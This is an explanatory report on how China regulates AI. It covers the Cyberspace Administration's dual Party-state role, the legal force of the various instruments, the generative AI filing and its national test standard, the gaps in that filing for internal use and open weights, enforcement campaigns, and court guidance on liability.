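# Regulatory capacity and political commitment in China's governance of AI

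## Who regulates AI in China, and with what powers?

China has no general law on artificial intelligence. It regulates AI through separate, narrower rules, first on recommendation feeds in 2021, then on deepfakes, chatbots, labels for AI-generated content, and AI companions. Several agencies write and enforce these rules together. The lead agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), grew out of an office for policing online content and is both a Communist Party body and a state regulator.

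### Party and state

China's National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass laws, and the State Council, which is roughly a cabinet, runs the ministries. The Communist Party has its own hierarchy of commissions and departments under its Central Committee, and that hierarchy outranks the government. In some fields, a Party body and a government body have merged into a single office with two names.

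In March 2018 the State Council described the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as "a single institution with two nameplates" and placed it among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee. The CAC fines companies under its state name. Its Party name is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and a 2018 conference report identified Xi Jinping as the commission's chair. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces the agency to the Party's propaganda system. In 2022 the CAC's director was also a deputy head of the propaganda department, and official biographies listed that title first.

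The CAC's status as a Party office has practical effects. Ministries normally publish their structure, budgets and a yearly report on open information, but DigiChina found none of these for the CAC. It is also unclear whether a company can sue the agency. A 2019 judgment held that the CAC's counterpart in the city of Harbin was not an administrative body that could be sued, but a year later the Shanghai office seems to have accepted being a defendant. No suit against the central office was found. The CAC also helps write the statutes it later applies. NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*, a page that tracks the law's history, lists the CAC as a principal drafter of the latest amendment.

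### Who does what

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was first responsible for online content. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and two laws of 2021, on data security and personal information, made it the coordinator for those fields as well. According to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), the CAC drafts AI rules, often with experts from think tanks attached to other ministries. It then brings those ministries in as co-signatories, which wins their support and adds to the means of enforcement. The signatories of a Chinese AI rule are therefore a fair guide to who has a stake in it.

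The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is usually the second regulator named, and its roles in promoting and regulating AI are in tension. It heads the eight agencies behind a plan to spread AI through factories, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). It also led nine other bodies in issuing ethics rules in spring 2026. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, these rules require universities, institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed. MIIT supervises the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank and testing body whose specialists have worked closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

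The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, did not sign the first two AI rules but signed the 2026 documents on AI companions and on AI agents, so the agency responsible for growth now helps draft AI policy. The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research and ethical guidelines and has mostly stayed out of rules for consumer products. The State Administration for Market Regulation handles national standards for AI products.

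The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, who, unlike the other agencies, can detain people for conduct that falls short of a crime. Under the Cybersecurity Law, they can hold a person for up to fifteen days for acts such as supplying tools made for network intrusion.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, supplies the technical detail. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, places it under the national standards administration, whereas The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) puts it under the CAC's direct authority. Both can be true if TC260 formally belongs to the standards administration but answers to the CAC in practice. TC260 recently set up a working group on AI safety, and Concordia AI is itself a member.

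Provincial regulators handle much of the routine contact with companies. For instance, the provider of an AI companion app must send a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office before launch, and again when the app reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) adds that provincial offices review these assessments on paper each year, and that the CAC can inspect on site and order an assessment from a provider that skipped one.

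Some of the state's strongest powers over AI companies lie outside the AI rules. In April 2026, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the office that screens foreign investment blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, which makes a general-purpose AI agent, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal.

### From law to guideline

These agencies publish laws, measures, opinions, standards and frameworks, and the English titles are a poor guide to what a company must obey. From the most binding to the least, the instruments are:

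1. **Laws**, which the legislature passes. The Cybersecurity Law is the main one for AI. A comprehensive AI law has been on official agendas since 2023 without a published draft.
2. **State Council regulations.** None deals specifically with AI, though some apply to it, such as the regulation on protecting minors online.
3. **Departmental rules**, which ministries and similar agencies issue. They bind companies and can carry fines of their own. Most of China's AI rules sit here.
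4. **Mandatory national standards**, marked GB. The Cybersecurity Law obliges providers of network products and services to meet them.
5. **Recommended national standards**, marked GB/T. In principle they oblige nobody. In practice, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*, they show where regulation is heading and companies commonly use them as a reference for compliance.
6. **Opinions, notices, guidelines and frameworks.** When an administrative agency issues an opinion or a notice, nobody can enforce it in law. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is also guidance.

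Departmental rules, the third rung, come from State Council agencies. The CAC is formally not one, so DigiChina raised the question of what legal category its rules belong to. The doubt probably matters less when ministries also sign the rules. Five agencies issued the AI companion rules as a joint order, citing three national laws as their basis, according to the opening lines of a law firm's Japanese translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

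| Subject | In force | Form | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Departmental rule | A registry where developers file details of their algorithms |
| Deep synthesis (deepfakes and other generated media) | January 2023 | Departmental rule | Labels on generated content that could mislead |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Departmental rule | Duties on training data, content moderation and complaints |
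| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2025 | Measures with a mandatory standard | Set methods for marking content |
| AI companions | July 2026 | Departmental rule | Limits on emotional dependence; no virtual partners for minors |
| AI agents | Issued May 2026, no effective date | Opinions | Tasks for regulators |

The fines in departmental rules are small. Fines under the companion rules range from RMB 10,000 to RMB 200,000 (about $1,500 to $30,000) and apply where no other law sets a penalty. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which would be a greater threat to most companies.

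### Do the agent opinions bind anyone?

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT released "Implementation Opinions" on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user with some autonomy. Under Item 11, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the cyberspace authorities and sector regulators are to decide where agents may operate in sensitive fields, and to apply filing, testing and recalls in accordance with laws, regulations and standards. A company has these duties only when a regulator imposes them under another instrument. Geopolitechs' commentary goes further than the text in stating that sensitive sectors "will face filing requirements, testing, product recalls". For everyday and office uses, the opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting and industry self-discipline.

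The rest of the text follows the same pattern, with no effective date and no penalties. For companies, it uses the verbs "encourage", "guide" and "support", and the closing section assigns implementation to the three issuing agencies. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) accurately calls the document "guidelines", because it directs officials without binding any company.

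The Implementation Opinions direct officials, in part, to promote the use of AI. According to the CAC's explanation, translated in the newsletter Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), the opinions carry out a State Council policy that aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027.

Stricter rules for agents may follow. The opinions support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security, and TC260 has proposed eight agent standards, six of them for the next year or two. The 2023 rules on generative AI already cover any agent that runs on a language model and serves the public.

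### The Cybersecurity Law after January 2026

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding its first article on AI, and the new version took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 20, as translated by Georgetown University's CSET in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), commits the state to support research, algorithms, training data and computing power, to improve ethical norms, and to strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". The article places no duties on developers, and none of the law's penalty articles refers to it. Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025) interpreted the amendment as a shift from the stalled comprehensive AI law towards a more flexible approach.

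The amendment's higher penalties have more force, though they apply to networks in general. A network operator that neglects basic protection, for example by keeping no logs or having no emergency plan, faces a warning and a fine of up to RMB 50,000. The maximum rises to RMB 500,000 if the operator refuses to correct the fault or causes harm, and to RMB 2 million for severe consequences such as a large data leak. For exceptionally severe consequences, it is RMB 10 million, or about $1.5 million. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026), a summary of the amendment, reads this top tier as applying to operators of critical infrastructure. The maximums were previously RMB 1 million for operators of critical infrastructure and RMB 100,000 for other operators.

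Regulators can respond to these technical failures only with orders, warnings and fines. The law reserves some of its harshest penalties for failures to control speech and identity. If an operator does not stop banned information from spreading, Article 69 lets regulators suspend its business, close its website or app, or revoke its licence, and in the gravest cases it requires a measure of this kind on top of the fine. Regulators have the same closure power over operators that fail to check users' real names.

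None of the penalties depends on how capable or dangerous an AI model is. The closest provision bans supplying programs "specifically used" for intrusion and similar attacks, which probably does not cover a general-purpose model that is good at hacking.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

The word translated as "security" in Article 20's "security supervision" is *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security, so translators have to choose. CSET uses "security", while Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025) described the article in English as one on "safe and sound development". Sinocism's version of the agent opinions translates the same two characters as "safety" in "safety and controllability" near the top and as "security" in "security assurance" a little further down.

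AI *anquan* can mean keeping banned political content out of a chatbot's answers, protecting servers from intruders, or keeping an advanced system under human control, so when an official promises more of it, the aim is unclear. Sometimes one document combines these aims. TC260's 90-page report on agents deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, but it also proposes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. What a provision requires someone to do is therefore a better guide to its aim than the word *anquan*.

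### Capacity, commitment and enforcement

Even when a binding rule sets a clear duty, regulators may be unable to apply it, the leadership may be unwilling to accept the drawbacks of applying it, and enforcement may not follow. **Regulatory capacity** is a regulator's legal powers, staff, expertise, information and ability to make firms comply. **Political commitment** is the leadership's willingness to accept drawbacks, such as slower growth or delayed products, for a stated goal. **Enforcement** is the action regulators actually take against companies, such as inspections, orders, fines and removals from app stores. Inferring one of these from another is often a mistake.

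The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules shows some commitment without the capacity to match. It required both training data and chatbot output to be "true and accurate", when no developer knew how to stop language models from making things up. The CAC was proposing a heavy burden on a young industry but had little means of checking whether companies complied. Sheehan reports that in early meetings with companies about their algorithms, its officials "displayed little understanding of the technical details". The final version was much less restrictive, so the commitment also had limits.

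With agents, by contrast, regulators have more power than the leadership has shown commitment to using. They can already draw on existing law to demand filing, testing or recalls in sensitive sectors, but the May 2026 opinions set no deadline for doing so, while the adoption target has both a number and a year. The leadership may be willing to slow agents down, but regulators' power to do so is not evidence that it would.

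Regulators can also act without clear legal power, as the CAC did against the ride-hailing company DiDi in 2021. Two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion on the New York stock market, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review, halted new user registrations and soon ordered the company's apps out of Chinese stores. The review had political commitment behind it, since Party policy had just called for closer scrutiny of data crossing the border, but it lacked a clear legal basis. DigiChina points out that the law at the time did not require approval for a foreign share sale, and that the listing did not appear to meet the standard for a review. Eight days after the review began, the CAC published a draft rule to bring foreign listings like DiDi's under review. A year later it fined DiDi $1.2 billion, some eight hundred times the highest fixed fine in today's Cybersecurity Law, and withheld the full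 decision on national security grounds.

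## What must a developer do before releasing an AI service?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) moved against DiDi without a clear rule, but it has one for chatbots and image generators. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, a company that offers such a service to the Chinese public must in most cases assess its safety and file it with the regulator before launch. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed this filing, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest of its regular notices.

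### Which services must file

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English translation from AGORA, require a security assessment and a filing only for services that meet two conditions. Under Article 2, the service must generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, it must also have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define that phrase, which also appears in the 2022 rule on recommendation feeds.

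On a plain reading, the test is how much a service could influence the public. A publicly available app that writes poems and comments on the news probably has to file, while a system sold to a few banks to find software flaws probably does not.

The paperwork required depends on who controls the model. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a vendor's guide, a company must complete the full filing if it trained its own model, runs an open-source model itself, or has altered a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A company whose app only calls an already filed model over the internet can use a lighter procedure, registration, which the local cyberspace office handles alone. The CAC counted 955 registered apps and functions at the end of October.

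### From self-assessment to filing number

The company first tests itself, then assembles a package. According to the compliance vendor Tech Jacks Solutions, the package contains an application form, the security self-assessment, a list of blocked keywords, the test questions (including those the model should refuse) and the rules for the people who label training data.

According to a guide from the Guangzhou city government, the package goes to the provincial cyberspace office, which reviews it and sends it to the CAC in Beijing for a second review. If the CAC accepts the filing, it publishes the service's name and number. The Measures set no deadline for this decision and list no grounds for refusal. Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that it takes three to six months. Beijing's city officials report a shorter average of two months in GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced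 to 2 months* (2026). They say they had introduced one-to-one guidance for applicants, and that 216 models in the city had completed the filing by February 2026.

Much of this procedure does not appear in the Measures. Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and to file their algorithms. It does not mention a separate filing for large models or specify when the assessment is due. The CAC created the model filing while applying the article. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports, from people who had dealt with the system, that the procedures are "poorly formalized and constantly changing". This is a nuisance for applicants, but it lets the CAC change its requirements without rewriting the Measures.

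Once the service is live, the provider must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, retrain the model and report the matter. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data, the labelling rules and how the algorithm works. A company that skips the assessment risks suspension, which happened to several in Shanghai, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region*.

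Regulators pay much less attention to updates than to launches. Under the national test standard, a provider should repeat its own safety assessment after "important" updates and keep the record, but the provider decides which updates are important. The CAC's latest notice reports one changed filing in September and October 2026, on a list that already had more than 1,100 services. Developers revise their models far more often than that, so most revisions probably reach users under the old filing.

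The list grew from 748 services at the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) to 1,112 at the end of August 2026 (Yicai, *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026). The CAC added another 133 in the next two months, or more than two a day. At that pace, officials seem unlikely to examine each model in depth, though nobody outside the agency knows how many people do the work.

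### The separate algorithm registry

The algorithm registry is older than the model filing, and companies often confuse the two. The registry began with the March 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms and covers five kinds of algorithm: those that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter search results, or dispatch work such as deliveries. The law firm Han Kun explains that the 2023 rule on deepfakes extended the registry to companies that supply the technology behind deepfake services.

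Within ten working days after its service starts, a provider must enter its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment and a text for publication. On paper, this is a notification and does not delay the launch. The Guangzhou guide lists four documents to upload, including a signed promise to comply. According to Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a corporate group can name the subsidiary that controls the algorithm to file. A company launching a chatbot on its own model normally goes through both procedures, since Article 17 also requires the algorithm filing.

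### What the test standard measures

The self-assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025 (translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026). The standard grew out of a technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* shows that the earlier document used the same core measure, the share of sampled answers free of 31 listed risks. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the current standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

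The standard is formally only recommended, as Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026) notes, and its test methods are in an appendix marked "for reference". But its introduction gives filing and registration as purposes, so an applicant would be unwise to ignore the standard. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

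The 31 risks fall into five groups. The standard sets a minimum number of test questions for every risk, and a minimum number of blocked keywords for those in the first two groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk | Keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, obscenity | 50 | 200 |
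| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 | No minimum |
| Violations of others' rights | 7 | Danger to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 | No minimum |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or automatic control | 20 | No minimum |

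The keyword library must hold at least 10,000 entries in total and be updated weekly, and the question bank must hold at least 2,000 and be updated monthly. The provider writes the questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random for a test marked by people and at least 1,000 for a test marked by software, and at least 90% of the model's answers must pass in each. Both tests apply to the model's output before any outside filtering.

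Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions from the first bank, which contains questions it should refuse. The second bank contains questions it should answer, and it may refuse at most 5% of a sample of 300 or more. This bank must include questions on China's political system, history, ethnic groups, and heroes and martyrs, so a developer cannot pass by making the chatbot refuse every question about China.

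A provider must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". In a manual check of at least 4,000 items sampled from the filtered data, at least 96% must be clean.

The items on subversion, separatism, and harm to national security or the national image are plainly political, and "false and harmful information" often will be. But the same group also includes pornography and the promotion of violence, and the nine kinds of discrimination would be familiar to content moderators anywhere, so it would be wrong to call the whole test censorship.

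Far fewer items deal with physical harm. One concerns endangering another person's physical or mental health. The items on promoting terrorism and violence also touch on physical harm, as do the two on sensitive services, since a wrong answer in medicine or automatic control can injure someone. None of the 31 items mentions malware, cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or a model that evades human control. A tester could classify some of these under "other content prohibited by laws" if the provider had written questions about them.

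The standard's cybersecurity rules protect the model from attackers. Providers must check their models for backdoors, audit the open-source code they use, watch for malicious inputs and train models on separate machines from those that serve users. These rules do not require providers to measure what a model could do to other people's networks.

### What a 90% pass mark can show

Suppose a tester puts 1,000 questions to a model. It passes if no more than 100 answers contain a listed risk.

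This works well for common failures. A model that fails on 5% of such questions will produce about 50 bad answers, give or take 14, and is practically certain to pass. One that fails on 15% will produce about 150, and its chance of passing is below one in 100,000. Luck matters only near the 10% limit. A model with a true failure rate of 12% passes about 3% of the time, and one with a rate of exactly 10% passes about half the time.

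Now take a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers. The chance that it appears at all among 1,000 is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 1%.

If a service fails once in 100,000 answers, about 99 in 100 tests of 1,000 questions would miss the failure. In the other test, it would count as one bad answer, and the test allows 100. Even a perfect score is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the actual rate in this example. A tester would need about 300,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once. A service that gives ten million answers a day would produce it about 100 times daily.

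One reasonable objection to this arithmetic is that testers choose questions to provoke trouble, so the questions are not a random sample of what users type. If a failure is rare only because few people ask for the dangerous thing, twenty well-aimed questions may expose it at once. This is the best reason to write questions about malware or pathogens. It does not help with failures that depend on an odd phrasing, a long conversation or a combination of tools that no tester thought of.

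Exposing the failure would not be enough either, because every bad answer counts the same toward the pass mark. If a bank had exactly 2,000 questions, including the minimum 20 on endangering health, a random draw of 1,000 would contain about ten of those 20. A model that failed all ten would lose one percentage point and could still pass comfortably. The refusal test might also miss the failure, because its question bank only has to cover core values and discrimination. An average is a sensible measure for insults or copyright violations, where fewer is better, but makes much less sense for instructions that could kill many people the first time somebody follows them.

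### What escapes the procedure

Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory can therefore use its strongest model internally for months, to write code or direct experiments, without filing anything. Some institutions keep their own records. Peking University, for example, has a form on which project leaders state whether a model serves only its developers, one department, the campus or the public, and whether the underlying model has a filing number.

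The same exemption applies to research, although the ethics committees required by the spring 2026 rules provide some oversight. Experts give high-risk projects a further review, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, but laboratories review most projects themselves.

The Measures require providers to use training data from lawful sources, respect copyright and obtain consent for personal information. They do not require anyone to notify the government before training a model, however large, and they set no threshold of computing power. Under the standard, an assessor checks training largely by reading records after the model has been built.

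*Open-weight release* is the least certain of the five. The Measures define a provider as someone who uses the technology to provide a service, and they expressly include services that other software can call, but they do not mention publishing a model's weights for download. On a plain reading, whoever uploads the weights provides no generative service, and the duty to file falls on the company that later runs the model for the public. The deepfake rule's duty on technology suppliers might apply to some publishers, but they would have to register a description of the algorithm, not a test of the weights. In practice, a developer that also runs a public chatbot on the same model will have filed the chatbot, but someone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards examined in that filing.

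Models that run on a phone are treated differently because the manufacturer still provides a service. The standard requires activation through official channels, safety logs and a keyword filter on the device. Ten phone-based services completed the filing between July and October 2026.

Services offered only abroad fall outside Article 2, which concerns the public in mainland China. A Chinese company could sell a model to customers in Brazil or Germany without filing it at home. Foreign services that reach Chinese users are covered, and the CAC can have them blocked if they break the rules.

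### Could the filing stop a dangerous model?

Some observers think China already has most of what it needs to control the release of advanced models. In *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, an article for the trade publication Compliance Week, Hogue-Spears compared the filing with the hurried US response of June 2026. Within a month, the US government had announced voluntary testing before release, used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model with advanced hacking ability, off the market for 18 days, and asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. Hogue-Spears argued that China had published its release requirements in 2023 and would need only a few additions when a Chinese company builds a comparable model. IRM UK's *How China Made AI Governance Operational* (2026) likewise describes the filing as a gate within the release process.

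Hogue-Spears names three additions to the assessment: disclosure of advanced cyber and autonomous capabilities, tighter control of changes after a model is retrained or connected to new tools, and conditions on access written into the registration. These additions would require new standards but "no new legal theory".

For a chatbot on general release, regulators could probably require a cyberattack test without new legislation. Companies already know how to assemble evidence for a regulator, officials already have the right to ask how a model works, and the authorities can suspend a service that does not comply. Article 17 refers to "relevant state provisions" without listing them, so the CAC could probably ask for the test at the next filing, and TC260 could add it to the standard.

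Hogue-Spears expects Beijing to let agencies and trusted institutions try a dangerous model first, then offer monitored access, and only later release a reduced version to consumers. He calls this sequence "the one the filing system already knows how to run". But a model that only approved institutions can use is arguably not a service to the public, so under Article 2 the filing requirement would cover the reduced consumer version but not the most dangerous one.

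The article also describes the existing check as a "government security assessment", but the provider writes the questions and conducts the assessment, and officials review the file. That may be adequate for detecting obscenity, which any official can recognise in an answer. Judging whether a model could break into a power company's network takes specialists, computing power and a serious attempt to get the model to show that ability, which the provider has an obvious interest in not making.

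To turn the filing into a check on dangerous capabilities, then, Beijing would have to add at least the following:

1. A trigger that depends on what a model can do, or on the computing power used to train it, whatever its audience. TC260's non-binding framework of September 2025 already grades systems by intelligence and scale of use, so a starting point exists on paper.
2. Coverage of internal use, of access for selected customers and of the publication of weights. For open weights the check would have to come before the upload, because nobody can recall a file once others have copied it.
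3. Tests for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons, each with its own limit. One working attack could then block a release, where today it would disappear into an average.
4. Testers who do not work for the developer. State-backed laboratories run some tests of this kind, but the filing does not require them.
5. A new test when the developer retrains the model or connects it to tools, with the result going to the regulator.
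6. An explicit power to refuse a release or attach conditions to it, and a deadline for deciding.

The third and fifth could probably come through standards and the CAC's instructions, at least for public services. The second needs a change to the Measures or a new rule, because a standard cannot extend a rule to activities the rule exempts. That should not be legally difficult, since the CAC and six other agencies issued the final Measures in July 2023, three months after the public draft, without a vote in the legislature.

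Open weights would be politically harder. Hogue-Spears calls them China's most successful means of spreading its AI abroad and expects their release to be the hardest decision. Beijing appears to have begun considering the issue. The same article reports that the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Those talks took place outside the filing system.

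## What happens to companies that break the rules?

A company that skips the filing or breaks another AI rule is most likely to hear from the regulator during a campaign. The CAC ran campaigns against AI misuse starting in April of both 2025 and 2026, as part of a series called Qinglang ("clear and bright"). During the 2026 campaign, regulators and platforms removed more than 11 million posts and other items in about four months. The CAC's two progress reports on that campaign mention fines once and give no amounts.

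### How a campaign runs

The CAC plans its Qinglang campaigns as a yearly programme and opens each with a written notice. The Central Cyberspace Administration's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* (2026), for example, began a two-month campaign against malicious hype about companies. It went to the Party cyberspace office of every province and took effect at once. Local officials therefore learn through the Party's own hierarchy what to look for and for how long.

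The CAC announced the four-month AI campaign on 30 April 2026, as Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported. The campaign had two lists of targets. The first, summarised in MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026), covered problems with AI services themselves: missing filings, weak safety review, unsafe training data, data poisoning (planting material to corrupt what a model learns) and poor labelling. The second covered what people make with AI, such as fake news and impersonations.

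Platforms check themselves and do much of the deleting. Provincial offices supervise and inspect them in different ways. Beijing's office combined platforms' self-checks with routine patrols, technical scans and tips. Guangdong's added human re-checks, site visits and summonses, in which officials call in a company, tell it what is wrong and demand a correction. Zhejiang's gave major platforms individual compliance advice.

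Finally, the CAC publishes totals and a selection of cases as a warning to others. It reported on the first phase on 6 July and on the second on 2 September, just after the four months ended. Enforcement continues after a campaign ends because other drives overlap with it. *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the CAC had already announced a month-long clean-up for the Spring Festival holiday, covering AI misuse and the "malicious incitement of negative sentiments". A separate drive on labels for short videos began in May.

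### What the 2026 campaign removed

In the first phase, regulators dealt with more than 14,000 AI products (including websites, apps and agents) and more than 26,000 accounts, according to *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (中国网信网, 2026), published on the CAC's website. They also took more than 1,300 AI goods off sale and removed nine open-source datasets. The CAC did not say what was wrong with the datasets.

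The CAC also opened a special online section where the public can report irregularities in AI applications. Jiangsu province set up its own channel for five kinds of complaint, including data poisoning and missing labels. These reports give regulators information that does not depend on companies' own checks. Users can report a fake video or an obscene chatbot, but they cannot see what happens inside a laboratory. The CAC has not published how many reports it received in the first phase or how many led to action.

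For the second phase, 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reports action against more than 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Some press reports, including 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026), wrongly present the 5.61 million as the total since the campaign began, even though the first phase alone had already passed six million items.

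The table compares these totals with those for the first phase of the 2025 campaign, reported in Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025), and for a drive against unlabelled AI content, reported in TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026).

| Drive | Results published | Items removed | Accounts penalised | AI products, websites or apps |
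|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 AI campaign, first phase | June 2025 | Over 960,000 | Over 3,700 | Over 3,500 |
| Unlabelled AI content | February 2026 | Over 543,000 | 13,421 | Not given |
| 2026 AI campaign, first phase | July 2026 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 | Over 14,000 |
| 2026 AI campaign, second phase | September 2026 | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 | Over 2,400 |

The cases published in the second phase fall into seven groups. Six involve accounts on services such as Douyin, Kuaishou and WeChat. Their owners had, among other things, rewritten *Journey to the West* as lurid nonsense, faked scenes of disasters and rescues, swapped public figures' faces into vulgar dances, and made cartoons showing cruelty to children. Only the seventh group concerns AI products, several of which hosted agents with pornographic pictures or dialogue. So most of those punished in that phase's published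 cases were users of AI rather than the companies that build it.

### Four cases

On 28 April 2026, two days before the campaign opened, cyberspace regulators announced action against the video editor Jianying, the companion app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. All three belong to ByteDance, one of China's largest internet companies, and had failed to follow the rules on labelling AI-generated content. According to DoNews' *即梦AI*, the regulators summoned the operators, warned them and ordered them to correct the fault. It mentions no fine or suspension. Such a penalty would directly cost a company of ByteDance's size almost nothing, although public criticism of three products at once may have been unwelcome, and a company that ignores a correction order risks a heavier penalty.

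A year earlier, in May 2025, the National Cybersecurity Information Center, part of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, named 35 apps from one app store that had collected personal data without authorisation or without needing it. The list included the chatbots Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi, whose makers, Zhipu and Moonshot AI, are among China's best-known AI start-ups. OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records the public naming and "regulatory scrutiny", but no fine.

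A much smaller developer faced the harshest outcome. Its companion app, Alien Chat, had a little over 100,000 registered users. In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai convicted two people behind the app of producing obscene material for profit, because its chatbots had engaged in sexual conversations with paying users. One received four years in prison and the other eighteen months, and both appealed. The court applied the criminal law on obscenity, which predates chatbots, rather than any of the CAC's AI rules.

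The fourth case is a group of agent services in the September 2026 report. The CAC identified them only by partly masked names, such as "N\*\*t" and "甜\*圈". Their agents' cover pictures, profiles and conversations contained pornography and other material harmful to children. The CAC said that services that refused to correct this faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. It did not say which service received which penalty, and outsiders cannot tell how large the companies are because their names are masked.

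### What private lawsuits can add

People harmed by an AI service can also sue. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first set of rules on AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), which gives judges 24 articles of guidance. The document interprets existing statutes, mainly the Civil Code. Unlike the May opinions on AI agents, it is addressed directly to the courts that decide cases.

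Unless a statute provides otherwise, liability for harm caused by an AI system depends on fault, so a victim must show that the system's developer, provider or user did something wrong. Judges are to consider how autonomous the system is, how large its potential risks are, what precautions the company took and what others were technically possible. People's Daily said this approach was meant to spare a young industry from liability heavy enough to discourage innovation.

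For generative AI, the court adapted the notice rule that already protects internet platforms. If a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, the victim can send the provider a notice with initial evidence and proof of identity. If the provider then fails to take timely steps, such as stopping the false output, it is liable for the damage. The same rule applies to the provider when a user deliberately prompts the model to produce the false claim, but the user is also liable. The court official Zhou Jiahai said in 央视新闻's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担* (2026) that providers cannot foresee every prompt or be expected to check every output in advance.

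This is less demanding than the CAC's regime, under which a provider must test for harmful output before launch. But according to People's Court Daily, the court's judicial committee stated that courts may still hold a provider liable without notice if the infringement was as obvious as a red flag. That exception comes from Article 1197 of the Civil Code, and the new guidance has no separate article on it. Chinese courts had already reached different results on invented output, clearing the provider in the country's first such case and holding one liable in another, where a model had made up a criminal charge.

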